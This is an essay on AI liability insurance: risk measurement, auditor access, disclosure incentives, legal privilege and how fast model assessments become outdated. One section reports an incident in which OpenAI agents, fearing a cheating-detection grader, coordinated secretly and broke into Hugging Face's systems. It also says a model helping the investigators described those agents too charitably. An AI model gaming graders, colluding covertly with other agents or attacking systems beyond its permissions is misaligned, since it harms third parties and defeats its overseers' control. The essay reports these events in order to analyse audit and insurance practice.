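An insurer could look for such a measurement by recording each customer's score when the policy starts and comparing it with later claims. Suppose it covers 500 customers, half with good scores and half with poor ones, and 25 of them make a claim in the first year. If the poor scorers are twice as likely to claim, the split will be about 17 to 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one year in nine, so the insurer could not be sure that the scores predicted claims. Three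 such years, with a combined split of 50 to 25, would be convincing, but by then most customers would have replaced the models that the insurer had tested.

Until someone publishes such a comparison, the probability term is only an evaluator's estimate. It may still be much better than a guess based on revenue and headcount. Proeve says most technology firms' insurers price their cover that way, including when they add AI to it.

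### Who the evaluator works for

Proeve objects that when the evaluator is also the insurer, its data are no longer independent. Whether that matters depends on who relies on the results. Munich Re pays claims itself, so a flattering evaluation would mainly hurt Munich Re. Armilla evaluates systems for which other insurers carry the risk, and those insurers have to trust its work. They can protect themselves by making Armilla's pay depend partly on later claims.

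AIUC has more roles than either. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It also helps customers fix problems before it tests their agents. The customer chooses the auditor, the agent to submit, and which of the agent's tools and data to include. A customer could therefore certify its safest configuration and advertise the certificate alongside a riskier configuration.

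Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. Their argument is good to the extent that AIUC does bear those losses. But Beazley underwrites the ElevenLabs policy, and an agency that earned only a commission would profit from each sale while the insurer paid the claims. The argument is also weaker for people who rely on the certificate without buying insurance, such as a bank choosing between two suppliers.

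Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, argued for outside testing when he told Fortune (2025) that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is independent of the companies whose agents it tests in that it did not build the agents, but it earns money from the companies' certificates and policies. In contrast, car insurers fund the US institute that crash-tests cars, and the institute sells no insurance.

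The same conflict affects the research. The formula, and much of the case for using tests in place of claims records, come from a paper whose lead author works for AIUC. The paper discloses this in a footnote that counts three AIUC employees among the authors, but the title page lists four. To limit the conflict, Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other standards on the same criteria and asked co-authors from outside AIUC to review the section. They acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others. It is also the only one they classify as performance-based, the quality they most want insurers to reward. The criticism that tests have not yet been shown to predict claims applies to AIUC's business as much as to the paper.

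Proeve would like a separate body to assess customers for insurers, as a credit rating agency assesses borrowers for lenders. One reason is that insurers may prefer not to test systems themselves. In his experience of cyber insurance, an insurer that found a weakness in a customer's network and did nothing could face a negligence claim. A separate body would remove that problem, but it would have the one Zeltser describes if customers paid for their own ratings.

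### What testing can price now

Insurers can already use tests to price frequent, fairly cheap errors in narrow tasks with checkable answers. Fraud detection and property valuation are examples, as long as conditions do not change too much. Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to events that happen often and cost little. An insurer whose estimate is somewhat wrong will find out within months and can correct the price at renewal.

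Test results can help an insurer price coverage for an AI agent that answers customers or handles refunds. The insurer can reasonably combine the measured failure rate with claims or litigation records if the policy has a low limit, because the limit caps how much the insurer would pay if either source were wrong.

An evaluator can identify some of the ways a rare disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. An insurer also can't price correlated losses from test results, because those losses depend on its whole set of customers. For copyright, testers can measure how often a model's output closely resembles protected work, but not the size of a claim over the model's training data.

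Developers of the most capable models face the most of these unpriced risks. AIUC wrote AIUC-1 for businesses that deploy agents, so it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

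## How much access would insurers need, and why do developers hold it back?

An evaluator can test only what a developer or deployer agrees to show. A business can open its own agent to testers, but only OpenAI can share the records of a prototype it never released. Access ranges from sending a model questions to reading internal records and interviewing staff. Insurers need the internal records more than the model's inner workings, but developers have the most reason to guard those records.

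### Four levels of access

With black-box access, an outsider can send a model questions and read its answers, as any paying customer can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that this is not enough. The paper compares it with white-box access, which adds the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two and covers some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and internal test results.

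Those probabilities can save an insurer a lot of testing. Suppose an agent must answer "approve" or "refuse" to a suspicious refund request, and approves one time in a million. A tester who sees only the answers would have to repeat the request about a million times to expect one approval, but a tester who sees the probabilities can read the rate after one request. This works less well for an agent that reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning differs from run to run. The probabilities for one request also don't show which unusual requests would make approval likely.

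Testers who have the weights can search for a request that makes the model fail. They can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the answer, and keep making the changes that make a failure more likely. They can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. As with other red teaming, an underwriter would learn more from this about how bad a failure could be than about how often one will happen.

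| Access | What an underwriter can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the model fails at ordinary tasks | Rare failures; behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |
| Partial internals, such as probabilities or the model's private reasoning | How close the model comes to failing, and sometimes why | Failures on requests that nobody tried |
| Full weights | How much damage a skilled attacker could cause; abilities the model normally hides | How customers use the model and what its errors cost them |
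| Documents and staff | Usage, near misses, planned releases, and how managers respond to warnings | Whatever nobody noticed or wrote down |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the first row, black-box access, as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access and show how the system would behave in practice. Both papers can be right, because the minimum may still be too little. An insurer of deployers may be able to set a price using only queries to the customer's own agent and the customer's logs.

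An insurer of developers needs the records in the last row. Estimating a year's expected loss starts with the number of uses and the number of incidents per use, and neither figure is in the weights. These records are also very sensitive. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four classes. It puts unreleased models and hidden reasoning in the third class, and information such as training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the fourth, the most sensitive. An underwriter could do without the training processes but would badly want the release dates and internal incidents.

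In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI assurance levels" to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommended the lowest level as a baseline for developers of highly capable models, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

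An insurer could use these levels to decide how far to trust an audit report. Trout and colleagues, including four from AVERI, advise insurers to speed up underwriting by using audit reports that customers already have. But the level measures only how thorough the audit was, so a high level doesn't mean the risk is low.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and terms of access. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that the researchers had pointed out. They spent six days at its offices in total and took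 no payment.

| What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning | Use of the internal prototype that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, though they could request more |
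| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Permission to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them |
| About $400,000 of free computing for analysis | The final say on publishing confidential details |

Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its own systems but could not read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had been talking on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given hacking exercises that could not be completed as instructed. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader,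 and the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be hacked in the intended way. An insurer could now ask every developer what share of its test tasks are impossible. Few underwriters would have thought to ask that before the investigators read the agents' reasoning.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. The investigators think some outside process killed them but do not know which, and the answer matters a great deal for pricing. If a safeguard stopped them, an insurer can expect the same safeguard to limit the next attack. If the cause was an unrelated technical event, the loss was small by luck, and the insurer should assume the next loss could be much larger.

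OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of safeguards, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. An underwriter would probably have started with those three. The agreement also excluded the role of training, although The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigations of serious incidents to examine how training and deployment had produced an agent's motives.

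In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) told OpenAI that, according to The New York Times, the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only one week. The investigators' account largely supports this. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI gave others less access. In another letter, the Office of Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs it was asked for and had instead pointed to published material, including the METR investigation.

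OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts. The investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except in the places they marked. They also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An insurer that hopes to renew a developer's policy would feel the same pressure.

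Access also does not guarantee understanding. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often described the agents' conduct too charitably. An insurer with a developer's complete logs would face the same problem, with fewer specialists to check the results.

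### Three dismissals

About five weeks after the investigators published their report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it.

OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

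The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company.

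Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. In their letter, the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations during this one, and they ask the company to spell out how staff may work with outside organisations. This matters to insurers whichever account is right, because until a developer spells that out, an engineer who meets an underwriter has good reason to say as little as possible.

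The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. An insurer that relies on a developer's own test results needs to know how good those tests are.

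The researchers were more accurate about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

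The missing Slack messages may be the greatest loss for underwriting. Casual messages between colleagues could reveal a gap that formal documents might never show, like the one between what an OpenAI team saw in May and what the company's leaders understood in July.

### Why safe developers should want to open their books

In theory, insurers could get the information without demanding it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why sellers of good products should reveal their quality voluntarily, which leads buyers to take silence as a sign of poor quality. The same reasoning applies to customers seeking insurance.

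Suppose five developers expect losses of $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $10 million a year, and each would pay any of the premiums below rather than go without cover. (These figures are invented and ignore the insurer's costs.) If none of them discloses anything, the insurer charges each the average of $6 million. The safest developer can save $4 million by proving its record, so it does. The average for the other four is now $7 million, so the second-safest developer also has a reason to disclose. Its disclosure raises the premium for the remaining three to $8 million, and the third developer's disclosure raises it to $9 million for the last two. The fourth discloses to save $1 million, and the insurer can work out that the one developer that hasn't disclosed has the highest expected losses.

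The argument that developers will disclose evidence to insurers without being compelled requires that disclosure costs nothing, that the insurer can check what it is told, and that the insurer knows each developer has the evidence.

If proving its record costs a developer $1.5 million, the fourth developer will stay silent, because disclosure would save it only $1 million. At a cost of $2.5 million, the third will stay silent too. Above $4 million, even the safest developer gains nothing by disclosing first, so the insurer goes back to charging everyone $6 million.

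An insurer has to ignore claims it can't check, because the worst developer can make the same claims as the best. A developer can let outsiders test a public model, but its statement that its unreleased models have never tried to escape is weak evidence unless outsiders can search the logs.

Bad risks can also hide when the insurer can't tell whether they have evidence to disclose, a case that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but each of the five developers has an even chance of having run the tests that would prove its record, and the insurer doesn't know which have. If the two riskiest have run the tests, they can hide the results by pretending they haven't. The insurer charges about $6.9 million to any developer that shows no results, which is well below the $10 million that the riskiest developer expects to lose. Developers that haven't run the tests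 expect to lose $6 million on average, so they pay extra because others are hiding their results.

This doubt is realistic in AI, because a developer may never have counted its near misses.

### What disclosure costs

Developers worry first about trade secrets. In METR's case, OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained and used the prototype, but an underwriter could manage without those. OpenAI also withheld some figures on the scale of the experiments, saying only that they involved at least tens of thousands of agent runs. An insurer would want the exact number. If 1,200 of 20,000 agents joined the message board, the rate was 6 percent, but if it was 1,200 of 80,000, the rate was 1.5 percent. A rival could use the same number to estimate how much computing OpenAI devotes to testing.

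Sharing access also creates a security risk, because each outsider who holds a secret is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two incidents of its own from 2026. In March, attackers found a flaw in a researcher's experimental app, stole a key to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. In May, others systematically probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models. At about that time, METR had accidentally placed some data from non-public models in a database that a bug left open to outsiders. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR believes the attackers did not. METR is a specialist, and handling such data is part of its core work. An insurer that held every leading developer's incident logs would be a more attractive target, and perhaps an easier one.

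Developers also have to consider how others will use what they disclose. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal draws on METR's findings, calls the disclosures "chilling" and refers to conduct that could be a federal crime. OpenAI would have faced questions about the break-in anyway, but inviting investigators in gave its critics better material.

Some developers may also fear that their insurer will use the evidence to avoid paying. Proeve, writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, says policyholders resist sharing internal data because it might count against them in a dispute over coverage. If a policy required the developer to stop any test that triggered a serious alert, logs like OpenAI's, which show staff letting a test continue after the alert of 27 June, would give the insurer an argument for refusing a claim.

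Withholding information is also risky, because an insurer may refuse a claim from a customer that breached Lord Mansfield's duty of disclosure. A well-advised developer should therefore disclose the serious problems it knows about before signing, and be more wary of giving the insurer continuous access afterwards. An insurer could ease that fear by promising not to use routine monitoring data to refuse claims, except in cases of fraud, though it would have to charge for giving up that defence.

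### Legal privilege

The rules of evidence give companies another reason to keep findings from insurers. In the United States, people who sue a company can usually demand its relevant internal documents. But attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. A company that shows a protected document to an outsider, such as an insurer, may lose that protection.

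*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, shows how lawyers' efforts to preserve legal privilege keep information from cyber insurers. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and the forensic investigators who find out how hackers got in. After a breach, the victim's lawyers typically took charge and hired the investigators so that privilege might cover the findings. Many told the investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and restricted who could see the conclusions even within the company. Lawyers also increasingly refused to give insurers any written account of what had happened.

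Cyber policies commonly pay for these investigations, so insurers were helping to fund evidence they often never saw. They knew how many breaches had occurred and what they cost, but struggled to find out which security failures had caused them, so they learned much less from their claims than they could have. Customers lost out too, because they could easily ignore advice that nobody had written down.

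AI developers have the same incentive, and probably a stronger one, given the size of the claims they face. OpenAI's arrangement with METR mostly avoided this problem because both sides agreed from the start that there would be a public report. A developer that expected lawsuits could instead ask its law firm to hire the evaluators. The insurer might then get only a summary of the findings by phone, with no document to compare with the next incident.

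Legal privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. A lawyer can keep a report confidential, but the other side in a lawsuit can usually still obtain the logs it analyses. Insurers could therefore ask for raw counts, such as the number of alerts each month, instead of opinions about the cause. A developer would have less legal reason to refuse, though a plaintiff could obtain the counts too.

### Why an insurer might prefer not to know

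Insurers do not always want the information either. Proeve warns that cyber insurers could face negligence claims if they find a weakness and ignore it. This concern is stronger for AI because, as he points out, its flaws are harder to define and there is no patch to install. An insurer that finds that a model sometimes deceives its users can't tell the customer to update the software. It has to exclude the risk, charge for it or decline coverage, and a court may later ask it to justify that choice.

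An insurer that inspects a developer's files also loses the defence that the developer concealed what the inspection found. Under *Carter v Boehm*, a policyholder does not have to tell an underwriter what the underwriter already knows. Even an underwriter who receives 1,300 transcripts and reads only 50 may have trouble arguing later that the developer concealed what was in the other 1,250.

Competition also discourages insurers from examining developers. Suppose an insurer spends $500,000 examining a developer and quotes a low price because it likes what it finds. The developer's broker can show the quote to a rival, which can infer that the examination went well and quote a slightly lower price without paying for its own. If the first insurer expects this, it will not pay for the examination. It can protect itself by making the developer pay, or by splitting the cost with the other insurers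 on the policy, since large policies usually involve several.

CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market matured without developing the means to verify customers' security. Insurers can evidently operate for years with little verification if claims are frequent enough for them to learn when their prices are wrong. An insurer of AI developers can't rely on frequent claims, because the losses it most needs to understand are rare.

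### Hirshleifer and the value of ignorance

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that even free, accurate information that reaches everybody at once can destroy insurance, because people can insure against a loss only while nobody knows who will suffer it.

Suppose ten developers trained their models on similar collections of books, and a court will eventually order one of them to pay $100 million, but nobody can tell which. Each can buy cover for $10 million, and a company that dislikes risk will do so. If an auditor then examines all ten sets of training records before anyone has bought cover and announces which developer will lose, no insurer will cover that developer for less than $100 million, and the other nine no longer need a policy. The total loss is unchanged, but one developer now bears all of it. Before the audit, the ten would have preferred to buy the insurance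 first.

Unlike adverse selection, the Hirshleifer effect occurs even when both sides learn the same thing, so better sharing of information makes it worse.

Uncovering a problem can make it uninsurable, and this argument against looking is strongest when nobody can act on what is found. A developer can't undo how it trained last year's model, and retraining without the disputed books would not cancel a claim for having copied them. If an auditor instead finds that an agent can leak customers' data, the developer can fix the agent, and the losses avoided may far exceed the value of the lost chance to insure the flaw. Insurers should therefore press hardest for evidence about problems that developers can still correct.

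The parties could also sign a policy first and investigate afterwards, with limits on how much the findings can change the price. But this works only if the developer knows no more than the insurer when it signs. A developer that has already seen its lawyers' private assessment will be most eager to sign when the assessment is bad, so the insurer still faces adverse selection.

### Ways to prove a point without handing over the files

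A developer can protect its weights and logs from theft much better by having evaluators work on site than by sending copies out. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI's terms for the new assessors include a secure on-site environment. An insurer could send its own evaluator on the same terms. On-site work gives less protection in lawsuits, because someone may still demand the evaluator's report. It is also slow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which no developer will want to repeat for each insurer on its policy.

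Insurers could instead share one confidential intermediary, like the separate rating body that Proeve wants. The intermediary would examine the developer's evidence and report its conclusions to every insurer, so the developer would open its files only once.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a useful model for such a body. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

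That last right bears on Grossman and Milgrom's argument. A bad risk can avoid detection by staying silent when an insurer can't tell whether the evidence exists. An intermediary that reports "we asked, and the company declined" removes that doubt without revealing the confidential information, and the insurer can raise its price. This depends on the intermediary being willing to report a refusal by a company that can end the arrangement.

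Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for security, since attackers could exploit a published flaw. But an insurer that signs a policy during the delay unknowingly covers the flaw. The developer should have to tell its insurer about it in confidence when it tells its engineers.

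An intermediary could reveal even less by giving only a summary score. In the earlier example, suppose it passes the developers with expected losses of $2 million, $4 million and $6 million, and fails the other two. The insurer would charge $4 million for a pass and $9 million for a fail. The safest developer would still pay twice its expected loss, but it would pay $2 million less than if the insurer knew nothing about the five developers and charged them all the same price, and it would reveal only that it had passed. Broad grades also preserve some of the insurance that Hirshleifer worried about losing, because developers with the same grade still share their risks. But a grade doesn't measure how large a single disaster could be or how many other policyholders it would affect, so an insurer would need separate evidence to set a limit.

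Insurers could also pay for access by reducing the premium, but the discount on a smaller policy might not cover a serious examination. Suppose an insurer charges 5 percent of the limit each year. A $50 million policy costs $2.5 million, and a discount of 25 percent, the most that good security earns in cyber insurance, is worth $625,000. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing, not counting people's time. For a $300 million programme, the reported size of OpenAI's cover, the same discount would be worth $3.75 million a year, which could pay for a serious examination.

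No realistic discount would cover the legal risk. If a document raised the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement like Anthropic's by one percentage point, it would cost the developer $15 million on average, four times that larger discount. Discounts are therefore more likely to work for deployers, whose logs expose them to less legal risk, and for evidence such as usage counts that would do little harm in court.

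Insurers have more bargaining power once they owe a customer money. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A developer waiting for $50 million has a much stronger reason to explain what happened than one hoping to save $625,000. The report would come too late to price the current policy, but it could improve the next one. In cyber insurance, lawyers kept such findings out of writing. The insurer would have to put the reporting requirement in the policy before anything went wrong to prevent this.

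## How long does an insurer's knowledge of a model stay true?

Even an insurer that received every record it asked for would know the model only as it stood on the day of inspection. Policies usually last a year, and the developer can change the model at any time during that year. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. A one-year policy can therefore outlast the product the insurer priced.

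### Plans at signing

The developer decides when to retrain a model, loosen a safeguard, add tools or retire a version, and when it signs the policy it often knows its plans for the coming months. Suppose its current model has an expected loss of $4 million a year, and four months into a one-year policy it intends to switch to a version with an expected loss of $10 million a year. The expected loss over the year is then $8 million. An insurer that based its price on a perfect measurement of the current model would charge $4 million, half of what it should, before costs.

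Developers can also choose when to buy. A developer about to release a riskier model gains by buying a year's cover first, while one about to add a strong safeguard does better to wait. The insurer then faces adverse selection even if it knows everything about the model already on sale.

In English law, the duty of disclosure that Lord Mansfield described applies before the contract is made. A developer should probably disclose an approved release date for a new version, though its view of how that version will behave is closer to speculation. If the developer makes its plans after signing, it generally need not tell the insurer unless the policy requires it.

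Developers guard such information even when they let outsiders see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. An underwriter would want some of that evidence, because faster research probably means the insured model will be replaced sooner.

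### Three changes to Claude Code

A developer can change how a product behaves without retraining the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes a decline in Claude's answers for some users to three changes, which Anthropic identified after investigating complaints for about a month. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding agent. A caching change meant to improve efficiency had discarded some of Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had also edited the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, to make answers shorter. It had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

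The changes affected Claude Code, an application called Cowork, and a toolkit for building agents. They did not affect the API, which lets a business's own software send requests directly to Claude. Two firms could therefore have used the same model with only one of them affected, and an insurer that had recorded only the model's name could not have known which one.

Anthropic knew it had made the changes but took weeks to connect them to the complaints. An insurer given advance notice would have known what Anthropic planned to change, but not the full effect, which Anthropic had not yet discovered. Worse code is not necessarily an insured loss, but a similar change could make a payment-handling agent less careful.

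### An eightfold rise in a year

How fast models improve gives a rough idea of how quickly an assessment goes out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed on 50% of attempts.

Trout and colleagues, writing in July 2026, report that the length of task coding agents can manage doubles about every four months. Over a twelve-month policy, it would double three times, an eightfold increase. If the best agents could manage two-hour tasks when the policy began, they could manage 16-hour tasks when it ended. Between tests three months apart, the length would grow about 1.7-fold (2^¾).

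The result depends heavily on which models the trend includes, as estimates published in January by METR (2026) show.

| Models included | Doubling time | Rise over 12 months | Rise between quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.0-fold |

A more recent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If a four-month doubling time were off by 10 percent in either direction, the annual rise would be between 6.6-fold and tenfold.

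The length of task that a particular model can manage is much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a wider gap than the eightfold rise expected over a whole policy. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

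Expert forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks later, Cotra considered the predictions for software engineering much too conservative.

### Capability and risk

Task length measures capability rather than risk, so an eightfold rise does not mean eight times the losses. The trend describes the newest models, and a business that keeps using the version its insurer tested may see no rise at all. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade, unlike most paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from such benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times the actual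 figure at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google.

The same proportional increase in task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

An update's effect on losses depends partly on how the customer uses it. The travel company's agent in the earlier example had an expected loss of $400,000 a year, at $2,000 per costly error. Suppose a new model halves the error rate. If the agent keeps the same job, the expected loss falls to $200,000. If the improvement persuades the company to let the agent rebook whole tours, and an error now costs $6,000 on average, the expected loss rises to $600,000. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that capability is improving faster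 than reliability, so businesses may give agents larger jobs before they are reliable enough to do them.

The insurer needs to hear about the agent's new duties from the travel company, and about the new model from either the company or the developer.

### Contract terms

Insurers could respond to these changes by adjusting the contract or checking the model more often. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, says policies may come to include measurable warranties (conditions that the customer promises to meet) and triggers based on monitoring data.

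| Response | What the developer must provide | When the insurer learns of a change | Difficulty for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover for a named version | Stable version names and access to old versions | Before release, if the developer wants the new version covered | Its supplier may retire the version mid-policy |
| Notice of material changes | Release plans, if notice is due in advance | Before or after, depending on the wording | It can't report changes it hasn't heard about |
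| Shorter terms | Up-to-date answers at each renewal | At renewal, including any plans the insurer asks about | It may not know what has changed |
| Scheduled retests | Repeated access to the system | At the next test | It has to pay for or assist with each test |
| Telemetry | A continuing supply of data | Soon after the change | Its supplier holds much of the data |

Covering only a named version protects an insurer even if it doesn't know the developer's plans. A new version is uninsured until the insurer accepts it, so a developer that wants continuous cover has to tell the insurer about the new version before releasing it. But the policy would have to name more than the model. In the Claude Code case, it would have needed to specify the reasoning setting, the system prompt and the surrounding software. METR's tests also show how much such software can matter. When METR ran the same tasks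 through two testing systems, it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other.

A developer would have a reason to delay security fixes if every small change suspended its cover. But a policy that exempted routine maintenance might also exempt changes like the three that Anthropic had to correct.

A deployer could lose its cover because its supplier replaced the named version. The insurer could continue the cover for 60 days after any change the deployer did not choose, giving both time to test the replacement. But if thousands of the insurer's customers used the same supplier, the insurer would be covering an untested model for all of them at once.

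Trout and colleagues' proposal to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model would avoid that exposure, but it would leave the deployer uninsured against a faulty update it neither made nor knew about. The exclusion may also be impossible to apply if a claims handler can no longer test the version that made the mistake. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Developers would have to preserve old versions until claims were settled, which could take years.

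If the policy requires advance notice and the developer complies, the insurer will learn of planned changes. How much the insurer learns then depends on which changes count as material. A developer that expects a change to raise its premium has a motive to call it routine, while an insurer that asks about every edit will receive more notices than it can read. The policy would leave less room for argument if it required notice before specific events, such as releasing a newly trained model, giving an agent the power to make payments or switching off a safeguard.

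Because release dates are sensitive, the confidential intermediary described earlier could receive the notices and tell insurers only that the risk has changed. Release plans can also change after the notice, as they did when OpenAI slowed the release of Astra.

Deployers have good reason to promise less. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* advises companies to limit their answers about AI to specific dates, so that nobody can call those answers misleading after a later change. It also advises them to be explicit about any duty to update the insurer during the policy. A company should ask its suppliers about their AI and, if it can't find out, say so on the form. That admission helps an insurer identify a customer whose model might change without the customer knowing.

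Shorter terms limit how long a wrong price can last. If task length doubles every four months, it rises 2.8-fold during a six-month policy and 1.7-fold during a three-month one. A developer planning a release in month five would gain nothing by hiding it when buying a three-month policy, and would have to answer the insurer's questions again before the release.

But each renewal costs money. If a proper assessment costs $100,000, quarterly policies would require $400,000 of assessments a year, almost three quarters of the travel company's $550,000 premium. The customer also loses protection against turning out to be a bad risk, since the insurer can raise the price or leave within three months of a bad test result. And many liability policies cover claims made during the term even if the mistake happened earlier, so a three-month policy may still cover errors made by last year's model.

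### Retesting and telemetry

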